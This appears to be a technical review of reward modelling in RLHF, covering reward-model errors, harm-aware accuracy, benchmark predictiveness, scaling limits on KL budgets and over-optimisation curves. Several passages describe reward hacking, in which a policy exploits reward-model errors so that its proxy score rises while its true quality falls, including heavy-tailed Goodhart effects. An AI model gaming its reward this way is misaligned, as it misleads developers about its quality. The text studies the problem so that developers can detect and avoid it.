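This guarantee weakens rapidly as training continues. Suppose all feature vectors have length 1 and some scores are wrong by 2, the largest possible error on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose also that we want the policy to stay within 0.01 of one trained on the true reward, measured by the largest difference in the probability of any set of answers. For one unit of training time, equivalent to a single step of size 1 in the earlier examples, the theorem guarantees this only if the wrongly scored answers start with a combined probability below 4.5 in ten million. Each further unit divides that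 limit by about 22,000. This is a worst case, and real policies probably drift apart more slowly, but a rare answer with a very high score does gain probability and can come to dominate late in a run.

### Mediocre answers that get in the way

Suppose a policy gives the best answer with probability 0.01, a mediocre one with probability 0.19, and bad answers the rest of the time. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the policy's average reward is −0.638. The table shows how far a step of size 1 moves the logits, first with the true rewards as scores and then with the mediocre answer wrongly scored at −1.

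| Answers | Probability | True reward | Logit change with true rewards | Logit change with mediocre answer at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.19 | 0.8 | +0.273 | −0.004 |
| Bad, in total | 0.80 | −1 | −0.290 | −0.016 |

With the true rewards, training raises the mediocre answer's logit about 17 times as fast as the best answer's, because the policy gives the mediocre answer more often. Since probabilities must sum to one, the best answer's probability can fall at first even though its logit is rising. This happens if the bad 80% consists of seven or more equally likely answers.

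Progress nearly stops once the policy almost always gives the mediocre answer. When the mediocre answer has a probability of 99% and the best answer 1%, the average reward is 0.802, and the best answer's logit rises by 0.002 per step. Raising the best answer's probability from 1% to 50% would take about 270 steps. If it had first dropped to 0.1%, reaching 50% would take about 2,500.

Training avoids this detour when the mediocre answer is wrongly scored at −1. The average score is then −0.98, and the best answer is the only one that training pushes up. It reaches a probability of 50% within about 54 steps. Shang and colleagues call an error beneficial when it gives a low score to a mediocre answer that the policy produces more often than the best one.

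However, the benefit of the wrong score comes late in training. In the first steps, the policy trained on it keeps giving mostly bad answers, while the policy trained on the true rewards soon gives mostly mediocre ones. In a short run, the true rewards may well produce the better model.

By the same arithmetic, a reward error can be harmful even when the best answer still has the highest score, and this kind of error is easy to overlook. Suppose the common answer in the middle row is actually bad, with a true reward of −1, and the reward model gives it 0.8. Unlimited training would eventually find the best answer, but the policy first settles on the bad one and may stay there for the whole run. The more familiar harmful error is to score a bad answer above the best one, which leads to reward hacking, where the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

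### What the theorem guarantees

Shang's team prove that a mediocre answer can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time. They consider a single prompt and a linear softmax policy, in which each answer has a fixed feature vector and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the parameters. The feature vectors are orthonormal, so an update to one answer doesn't change the other logits, as in the table above. Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, without a KL penalty. There is one best answer, one mediocre answer with a positive reward, and a set of bad answers that all have the same reward of zero or less.

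Let p be the starting probability of the best answer. With the true rewards, the time needed to get close to the best reward is at least proportional to p^(−14/13). If the mediocre answer instead gets the same score as the bad ones, the time is at most proportional to 1/p, so the difference grows without limit as p shrinks. The proof shows that, with the true rewards, the best answer loses probability until the policy almost always gives the mediocre one, and that moving away from the mediocre answer then takes longer the rarer the best answer has become.

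"Arbitrarily long" refers to the difference between the two times. The theorem guarantees a ratio between them that grows only as p^(−1/13), so making the best answer a million times rarer raises the guaranteed ratio less than threefold. Both routes are very slow when p is tiny.

The proof also holds only for a narrow range of starting policies. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad answers must together have a probability between 4% and 8%, and the best answer must start below about one in a million. The worked example is well outside this range, as are the paper's simulations, where the mediocre answer starts at 50% and the best at 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy still stalls on the mediocre answer in these simulations, and for longer when the best answer is rarer. The same happens with gradients estimated from samples, so the effect occurs under broader conditions than the proof covers.

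The similarity of the answers matters more in practice. If the features of the mediocre and the best answer point in opposing directions, each update towards the mediocre answer lowers the probability of the best one, and the policy may never reach it. If the features are similar, raising the probability of one answer also raises that of the other. When the answers are extremely similar, giving the mediocre one some reward may even be necessary. A program with one bug is perhaps a useful step towards a correct one, whereas a polite refusal is probably not a step towards a helpful answer.

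The result also shows a limit of the reward variance check from the previous section. At the start of the worked example, the variance is 0.52 under the true rewards and 0.04 under the helpful wrong score, so the check would favour the true rewards, even though they lead to the stall. Their variance collapses only later, when the model gives the mediocre answer nearly every time.

### Harm-aware accuracy

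Nobody knows the true rewards in a real preference dataset, so most errors can't be sorted into these types directly. Shang and colleagues use a rule that needs only the reward model's scores and some samples from the policy. For a pair of answers, harm-aware accuracy counts the ranking as acceptable if

r(x, rejected) < max{ r(x, chosen), V(x) },

where V(x) is the policy's average score on that prompt, which the team estimated from ten samples. Say the reward model gives the chosen answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. Plain accuracy counts this as an error. If the policy averages 0.9 on the prompt, harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would push both answers down. If the policy averages 0.3, it's an error under both measures. The rule is lenient in one respect, since it also excuses low scores for chosen answers that are truly excellent.

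To test the measure, the team trained four language models with RLOO on about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts, using each of 13 public reward models in turn. ArmoRM was the simulated judge. The table below shows rank correlations between a reward model's accuracy on the training prompts and the gain in the judge's score, calculated from the paper's rounded results. The last two columns cover one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward.

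| Starting policy | Plain accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Gain with InternLM2-1.8B | Gains with the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.220 | 0.238 to 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −1.945 | 0.348 to 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.281 | 0.212 to 0.275 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.969 | 2.011 to 2.257 |

Harm-aware accuracy does better than plain accuracy for the two Llama models and makes almost no difference for the others. The paper reports no correlation as high as 0.4. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to differ clearly from zero, so even the improvement for the Llama models is uncertain. Still, picking the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy would have found the best one for both Llama models, while picking by plain accuracy would have lost 26% of the gain for the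 larger and 18% for the smaller. For OLMo, harm-aware accuracy would have led to a slightly worse choice.

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures are nearly identical for every reward model. It is a pretrained model without chat training, and its average answer probably scores so low that few rejected answers in the dataset score lower. The rule would then treat hardly any errors as harmless. Weighting each pair by how likely the policy is to write its answers, which should reduce the effect of errors on rare answers, did not consistently help.

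The same reward model can help one policy and harm another. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, whose plain accuracy of 82.8% put it in the middle of the group, produced the largest gain of all for OLMo but made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct much worse. When a GPT model compared Llama's answers before and after training, it rated the new ones better less than 1% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy takes the policy into account, but this reward model's scores were nearly the same for both policies: 85.0% for Llama and 85.4% for OLMo.

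The team found similar trends with another set of prompts, another simulated judge, and GPT-judged win rates. They suggest that the correlations remain weak because a ranking shows only which answer is better, not by how much, and because test sets leave out many of the answers that matter in training.

### When partial credit is a reward error

The classification also applies to verifiable rewards. Suppose an answer is useful only if it satisfies two requirements. Giving half a point for each requirement assigns a middling score to a useless answer that satisfies only one, which can stall training if the policy satisfies one requirement much more often than both.

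Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, adding the same two checkable instructions to each. One pair required the answer to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. When the model was much more likely to follow one instruction than the other at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With a reward of 1 for following both and 0 otherwise, it could learn both. When the starting probabilities were similar, both schemes usually worked. The team saw the same pattern with a Llama and an OLMo model.

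The all-or-nothing reward is unreliable, though. In the case where it beat partial credit, it succeeded in only about half of the runs, and in the others the model learned neither instruction. Each training step used 1,536 answers, so if one answer in 10,000 satisfies both requirements, only about one step in seven contains a success. In the other steps, every advantage is zero. With some other pairs of instructions, the model learned both quickly from partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed. For a policy that almost never produces a fully correct answer, Shang's team point to earlier work that started with partial credit and then switched to the stricter reward.

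### Whether benchmark scores predict trained models

Developers who choose a reward model from a leaderboard assume that accuracy on someone else's prompts carries over to their own training. This is a stronger assumption than any in the tests above, and it failed in Shang's experiments, where accuracy on the prompts of RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the gain from training. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest published score on that benchmark, 30.6, but gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the second-largest gain and the highest win rate with the GPT judge, 77%. The top scorer, at 84.1, gave the second-smallest gain and a win rate of 68%.

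In other studies, accuracy predicted training results better than it did in Shang's. For *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models from the same data by randomly flipping different shares of the labels. Each model served as the simulated judge for the other nine. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO and measured the gain from each reward model as a share of the gain from training on the judge itself. The rank correlation between accuracy on the original RewardBench and this share was 0.61 for PPO and 0.75 for best-of-N sampling. Their reward models differed mainly in label noise, whereas Shang's came from different developers and used different base models and datasets. This helps explain the stronger correlation, since accuracy is probably a good guide when little else varies. Even so, reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led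 to quite different results.

Wen's team also varied the test set. Replacing its prompts with new ones of the same kind weakened the correlation for PPO. Using the trained model's own answers instead of RewardBench's raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error. Comparing five answers per prompt instead of two helped slightly. On this evidence, matching the test prompts to those planned for training is more important than the source of the answers. However, Razin and colleagues warn that a mismatch in either can make measured accuracy misleading.

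Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence from real people in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They used nine reward models to pick preferred and rejected answers for training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a reward model in the training loop. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers. The reward models' accuracy on the benchmark's human comparisons had a correlation of 0.77 with the trained models' final ratings, while the reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with those ratings.

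A correlation of 0.77 from nine reward models is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.95, and Frick's team found it by comparing many candidate measures, which tends to inflate the correlation of the best one. They acknowledge that DPO on a fixed set of answers also gives the policy less opportunity to exploit errors than PPO does. The study is still useful for showing that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, presumably because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. It also found that four of the nine trained models were rated no higher than the model they started from, although the team had deliberately chosen popular, high-scoring reward models.

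*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, predicts PPO results less well. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks.

### Equal scores, different policies

Reward models with the same benchmark score can be right for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement before naming the better answer. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. Each then supplied the reward for training Qwen3-8B in a separate run. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

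The team had Gemini 3 Pro check whether the reasons behind correct verdicts matched reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, one of the benchmarks, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In the paper's example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but only because the sympathetic reply contains a bulleted list. In training, that judge would also reward cold replies with bulleted lists, and a policy that already uses lists would soon write more of them. The comparison suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the written reasons may not determine the verdicts, and the two judges differ in size, origin and many other ways.

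A more accurate judge can train a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. When judges and policies both had four billion parameters, the policies peaked at 961 Elo with verdict-only judges and 803 with reasoning judges. The policies were trained with a form of DPO that keeps sampling new answers. The ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter simulated judge that also gave verdicts without reasoning, which may have favoured the verdict-only judges. The two groups of judges were also trained by different methods, and a smaller follow-up with another simulated judge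 was inconclusive.

Best-of-N results can also hide such differences. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three ways of training a reward model gave similar results in best-of-N sampling, but with two of them the policy quickly got worse under PPO. A simulated judge again measured quality. Best-of-N selects among answers the starting policy already gives, whereas PPO can make once-rare answers common, so any errors in scoring those answers become common too.

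### Using a benchmark score

A benchmark with similar tasks is a reasonable basis for choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling. For policy-gradient training, *RewardBench 2* describes a good score as necessary but not sufficient for strong results. RM-Gemma-2B's success in Shang's runs suggests that a good score is not always necessary. A low score is still a reason to test a reward model before using it, but a lead of a few points doesn't justify choosing one model over another.

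A developer can learn more from the same kind of test by running it on the planned training prompts, with several answers to each, and reporting the score for the weakest category alongside the average. Measuring harm-aware accuracy takes little extra work because it uses the same ten samples per prompt as measuring reward variance. If the reward model is generative, the developer may be able to tell whether it relies on formatting or length by reading a few dozen of its correct judgements.

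Where an answer key exists, the reward can also be compared with true correctness during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged whether each of the 25,600 answers in every training run of Qwen3-1.7B was correct. The reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, so the judge remained slightly too strict and the policy never found answers that the judge consistently overrated.

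## Deciding how far to train for a given amount of preference data

A reward model learns human preferences only from the comparisons in its training data, so the number of comparisons limits how much any policy trained against it can improve. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives this limit for a simplified version of RLHF. The largest possible gain in true reward grows with the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. More data therefore justifies a larger KL budget, but doubling the number of comparisons adds at most about 0.7 nats to that budget.

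### A simplified model

The model treats RLHF as selection from a fixed pool of answers. The answers' true rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and the policy may give only relevant answers. The developer has labels for M pairs of answers, and picks the pairs without knowing the rewards or future prompts.

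The reference policy chooses among relevant answers without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can depend on the labels in any way, as long as its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. The trained policy's gain is its average true reward minus μ.

The share p represents how much a comparison for one prompt helps with another. Real prompts rarely have answers in common, so a comparison helps with other prompts through the patterns the reward model learns from it. Nobody can measure p directly, which matters when setting a budget.

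### Deriving the two limits

The limit from the KL budget rests on a general inequality. For any quantity f that depends on the answer,

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(f)].

This follows from the ideal solution in the first section. With λ = 1 and f as the reward, the highest possible value of E_π[f] − KL is log Z, where Z is the reference policy's average of exp(f).

Now let f = t·(R − μ), where R is the true reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. Under the reference policy R is normally distributed, so the average of exp(f) is exp(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

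gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

Doubling the gain therefore takes at least four times the KL divergence. The bound is fairly tight for a perfect reward model. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, which limits the gain to 3.44σ, and the best of 1,000 normally distributed rewards is on average 3.24σ above the mean.

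The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The labels contain no information about the other answers, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain is therefore at most the average of Z, where Z now stands for the largest value of R − μ among the relevant answers that appear in the comparisons, or zero if they are all below the mean.

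Since Z is either zero or one of these values, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over all of them. Taking averages gives

E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, so exp(t·E[Z]) obeys the same bound. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t leads to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The two limits combine into

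gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

### Worked numbers

The table shows the data limit for σ = 1 and p = 0.01. The last column is log(1 + 2pM), the KL budget above which the bound stops rising.

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | Largest useful KL budget (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.27 | 2.6 |
| 3,000 | 2.87 | 4.1 |
| 30,000 | 3.58 | 6.4 |
| 300,000 | 4.17 | 8.7 |
| 600,000 | 4.33 | 9.4 |
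| 3,000,000 | 4.69 | 11.0 |

Going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises the data limit on the gain by only 4%. With 300,000 comparisons, a KL budget of 4 nats limits the gain to 2.83, which is below the data limit. Above 8.7 nats, the data limit is the lower of the two, so a larger budget cannot raise the bound.

The largest useful budget depends on p as much as on M. With M = 300,000 comparisons, it is 6.4 nats if p is 0.001 and 11.0 nats if p is 0.1.

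### How close a policy can get

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come close to the bound when the dataset is very large. The developer picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which reveals their full ranking. On a new prompt, the policy draws a random subset of up to exp(K) relevant answers from this ranked set and gives the best one. Picking a particular answer out of s instead of a random one costs at most log s nats, so the policy stays within its budget. As K and p√(2M) grow, its gain approaches

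σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

Log √M is half of log M, so for a fixed p and very large M this is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound.

The difference is wider at practical sizes. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the developer can rank 774 answers, of which about eight are relevant to a given prompt. The best of these is only about 1.4σ above average, far below the ceiling of 4.17σ. Spreading the comparisons over more answers would help. If the developer compared each of 20,000 answers with 30 random others, a prompt would have about 200 relevant answers, and about six of them would win every comparison. Each of those six would be the best of 31 answers, or about 2.1σ above average. How the developer distributes comparisons therefore matters even when they know nothing about the rewards.

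These results explain why K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one gains nothing more from them. In the construction, too large a budget does no harm, because the proxy reward is the best estimate of the true reward given the labels, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher true reward on average. The scores of a trained network have errors that a policy can exploit, and with such proxies Gao and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then fall. The bound explains why the true reward has a ceiling, but it does not explain this fall.

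Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take these errors into account. They measure a reward model's error, ε², as the average squared difference between its score and the true reward on answers from the reference policy. They also define a coverage number C for the policy one would like to reach, which is that policy's average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). In the worst case, any method that samples answers from the reference policy and scores them falls short of the desired policy by at least

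¼ · √(C · ε²).

Suppose the desired policy picks at random from the best 1% of answers. Then C is 100 and the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. If ε is 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

For policies of this kind, C equals exp(K), so the shortfall stays constant if K rises by 1 each time ε² shrinks by a factor of e. In many simple estimation problems, the squared error is proportional to 1/M. If the same were true of reward models, the budget should again grow with log M. If their error falls more slowly than that, the budget should grow more slowly too.

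### Testing the data limit with a simulated judge

Aouad and colleagues simulated the judge with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to generate 600 answers to each of 1,000 user prompts, and grouped these into 300 pairs per prompt for the judge to label. They then trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as reward models on 600 to 300,000 of the labelled pairs.

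They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts using best-of-N sampling, with N up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8.0 nats). They also tried an idealised form of KL-regularised training, which reweights the 8,192 sampled answers by the exponential of their score. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average judge score reached at any optimisation strength. They fitted four two-parameter curves to these peaks. The table shows R², the share of the variation each curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

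| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out a gain that grows in proportion to M or √M, but they barely separate √log M from log M. For the smallest reward model, the difference is not statistically significant, and with noisy labels, log M fits slightly better. For the two larger reward models trained on exact labels, the team's tests favour √log M.

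The log M and √log M curves are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If they agree at both ends of that range, they differ within it by at most about 4% of the total rise. The choice between them matters more for extrapolation. The rise from 600 to 30 million comparisons would be 1.74 times the rise from 600 to 300,000 under the log M curve, and 1.59 times under the √log M curve.

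The team made the noisy labels by sampling each preference from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The upper bound is the same with noise, and the matching construction still works if the developer ranks answers by their share of wins. But the proof guarantees little for realistic numbers of comparisons. If the noise is on the same scale as the spread of the rewards, the proof's allowance for ranking mistakes stays above one standard deviation until there are about 10^70 comparisons. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem that the law holds with noisy labels.

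The good fit does not show that the model describes how reward models actually learn. In the experiment, each answer appeared in only one pair. If the rewards were independent, the labels would identify only the winner of each pair, and choosing a known winner gains 0.56σ however many pairs there are. The observed gains kept growing with M because the network applied what it had learned from one answer to others. The model represents this generalisation only through p. The model's normal distribution was also only approximate, as the judge's scores had a longer tail on the low side on four prompts the team examined.

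The experiment supports the ceiling more directly than the advice about the budget, because the team fitted the height of each peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurred. They used the judge's scores to find the peak, which a developer without a judge cannot do. They increased M by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so the law combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied prompts. They ran no policy-gradient training and used no human labels.

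Reward models may benefit less from additional data when the preferences come from humans. *WorldPM* (2025) trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preferences from public forums. Larger models and more data steadily improved the detection of deceptive answers, but results on subjective preferences showed no such trend. The paper tested the reward models, not policies trained on them.

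### When very high scores are not rare enough

The limit from the KL budget depends on how rare very high rewards are. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the σ√(2K) limit holds for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. With somewhat heavier tails, the bound gains a term proportional to K. The true reward also can't fall by more than σ√(2K), but this is a weak guarantee when the budget is large, since 8.7 nats allows a fall of 4.17σ.

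If the tails are much heavier, a policy can reach a very high average score with a small KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose one answer in a million gets a score of 1,000 from an error in the reward model, while the average is near zero. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats. If scores were normally distributed with σ = 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.4. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence, while their true reward is no better than the starting policy's.

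Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of this problem in the two open reward models they examined. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 answers by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. The researchers also searched for texts that Starling scores highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would need 13.35 nats of KL divergence to raise its average score by about 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed, and other reward models could behave differently. Capping the score prevents extreme values, though a policy can still exploit errors below the cap.

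### Collecting more informative comparisons

So far the developer has picked every pair in advance. Using earlier labels to choose each new pair would not raise the ceiling in this model, because an answer's reward is unknown until its first comparison, but it could bring the policy closer to the ceiling. For a single prompt with exact labels, a knockout tournament takes 300,000 comparisons to find the best of 300,001 answers, which is on average 4.6σ above the mean. Comparing every pair among 774 answers takes about as many labels, and the best of them averages 3.2σ above the mean.

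On-policy comparisons have a further advantage because real answers share features. After one round of training, the policy writes better answers, so the next comparisons use answers closer to what the developer wants. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse this for DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. If all the comparisons come from the starting policy, reducing the error to ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case. If the developer collects a new batch after every update, the number grows only with log(1/ε), so cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about twice as many comparisons instead of a hundred times as many.

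The proof assumes that the policy has fixed features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. It also requires a minimum batch size, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the target. The target is the ideal reweighted policy for a fixed KL penalty, so the result concerns how fast training reaches that policy, not how far a policy can usefully drift.

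The largest reported reduction in preference labels comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model while collecting labels from a simulated judge based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each prompt, the current policy generated sixteen answers. An ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicted which answer in each pair the judge would prefer, and the team requested a label for the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched the win rate of one trained on 200,000 labels for answers from the starting policy.

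By extrapolating both curves, the team project that a million labels collected this way would match a billion ordinary ones. Returns to data diminish so quickly that a modest improvement in quality is equivalent to a huge amount of extra data. By the data limit above, with p = 0.01, going from a million to a billion comparisons raises the ceiling by only 30%, from 4.45σ to 5.80σ. The comparison also didn't hold the KL budget fixed, since the penalty measured drift from a moving average of the policy instead of from the starting model.

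Other studies disagree about how much careful selection helps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt, then used an algorithm to pick two answers with a large predicted difference in quality for a language model to judge. DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs gave better average benchmark results than DPO on 60,000 random pairs. Selection reduced the data needed to train reward models by much less, as they took about 40,000 selected pairs to match the results of the full dataset without active selection. Picking the pairs with the most uncertain outcome, an approach close to Asghari's, led to worse DPO results than picking at random.

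*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting preference pairs instead of drawing them at random when all the answers came from the current policy. The experiments used online DPO and simulated judges to train models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. One method chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large predicted gap. Its win rates were no better than those from random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Selection did seem to prevent some collapses in general ability in Gemma-2B, the most fragile model.

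The different sources of answers may explain much of this disagreement. Thirty models of varying quality produce many uninformative pairs, so selecting pairs has more room to help than it would with samples from a single policy. Asghari's team also trained a separate reward model throughout the run, while Oh's team used DPO. On balance, the case for labelling the current policy's answers is stronger than the case for any particular way of choosing among them.

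### Setting a KL budget

Because p is unknown, the theory is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing the initial one. A developer with 300,000 comparisons could train a reward model on 30,000 of them and run best-of-N sampling at several values of N on held-out prompts. People or a separate judge would then score the selected answers to find the N at which quality peaks.

Suppose the peak is at 4 nats. Ten times as much data raises log(pM) by 2.3 and log(p√(2M)) by 1.15, so a reasonable budget for the full dataset lies between about 5.2 and 6.3 nats. This assumes the additional comparisons resemble the first ones in their prompts, the source of their answers and how carefully they were labelled.

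Starting at the lower end of the range is safer. The KL limit on the gain grows with the square root of the budget, so half the budget still allows 71% of the gain, whereas too large a budget can reduce the true reward. The result doesn't transfer exactly to policy-gradient training. Some of the KL divergence in such a run can come from changes that don't affect quality, such as different wording, so its true reward may peak at a different KL divergence than best-of-N sampling with the same reward model.

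## Recognising over-optimisation and deciding when to stop

Over-optimisation begins when further training still raises the proxy reward but no longer raises the true reward. Because the proxy reward rises both before and after this point, developers need a separate measure of quality to detect it. Each of the usual measures can be misleading in a different way.

### The original measurement

Gao and colleagues measured the whole rise and fall with the simulated judge described in the first section. Their policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, most with 1.2 billion parameters. The team trained the smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of the judge's 100,000 labelled pairs and used the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against each proxy with either best-of-N sampling or PPO. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

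With both methods, the judge's score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The change in true reward, in standard deviations of the judge's scores, followed

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α governs the initial rise and β the later decline, and both take different values for the two methods. The team found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. However, they chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

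Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd.

For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e², a KL divergence of e⁴ (about 55 nats), with a gain of 1.48. By d = e³, a KL divergence of about 403 nats, the gain is back to zero.

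If s is d divided by its value at the peak, a policy stopped before or after the peak keeps a share s(2 − s) of the largest gain with best-of-N and s(1 − log s) with reinforcement learning. For a given s, these shares do not depend on α or β.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of gain kept, reinforcement learning | Share of gain kept, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
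| Half | 95% | 91% |
| Twice | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

Both curves are nearly flat around the peak, so a noisy measure of quality will usually show the decline late. Training too long also loses more of the gain than stopping too early. In Gao's PPO runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run twice as long as the best one would therefore reach four times the KL divergence and lose 39% of the gain, while a run half as long would lose only 15%.

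### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models delayed the decline. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every proxy size, while β fell steadily as size increased. Because β appears in an exponent, small changes in it have large effects. With α still at 0.6, raising β from 0.2 to 0.25 moves the peak from 55 nats to 16 and cuts the gain from 1.48 to 1.01.

More data also helped, though with the diminishing returns that Aouad and colleagues later described. Gao's team found no equally clean formula for its effect. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve true reward, while training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

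Policy size mattered less. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and true reward was also nearly the same.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, because some of it comes from changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly. The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of true reward against proxy reward, although PPO reached a higher peak true reward.

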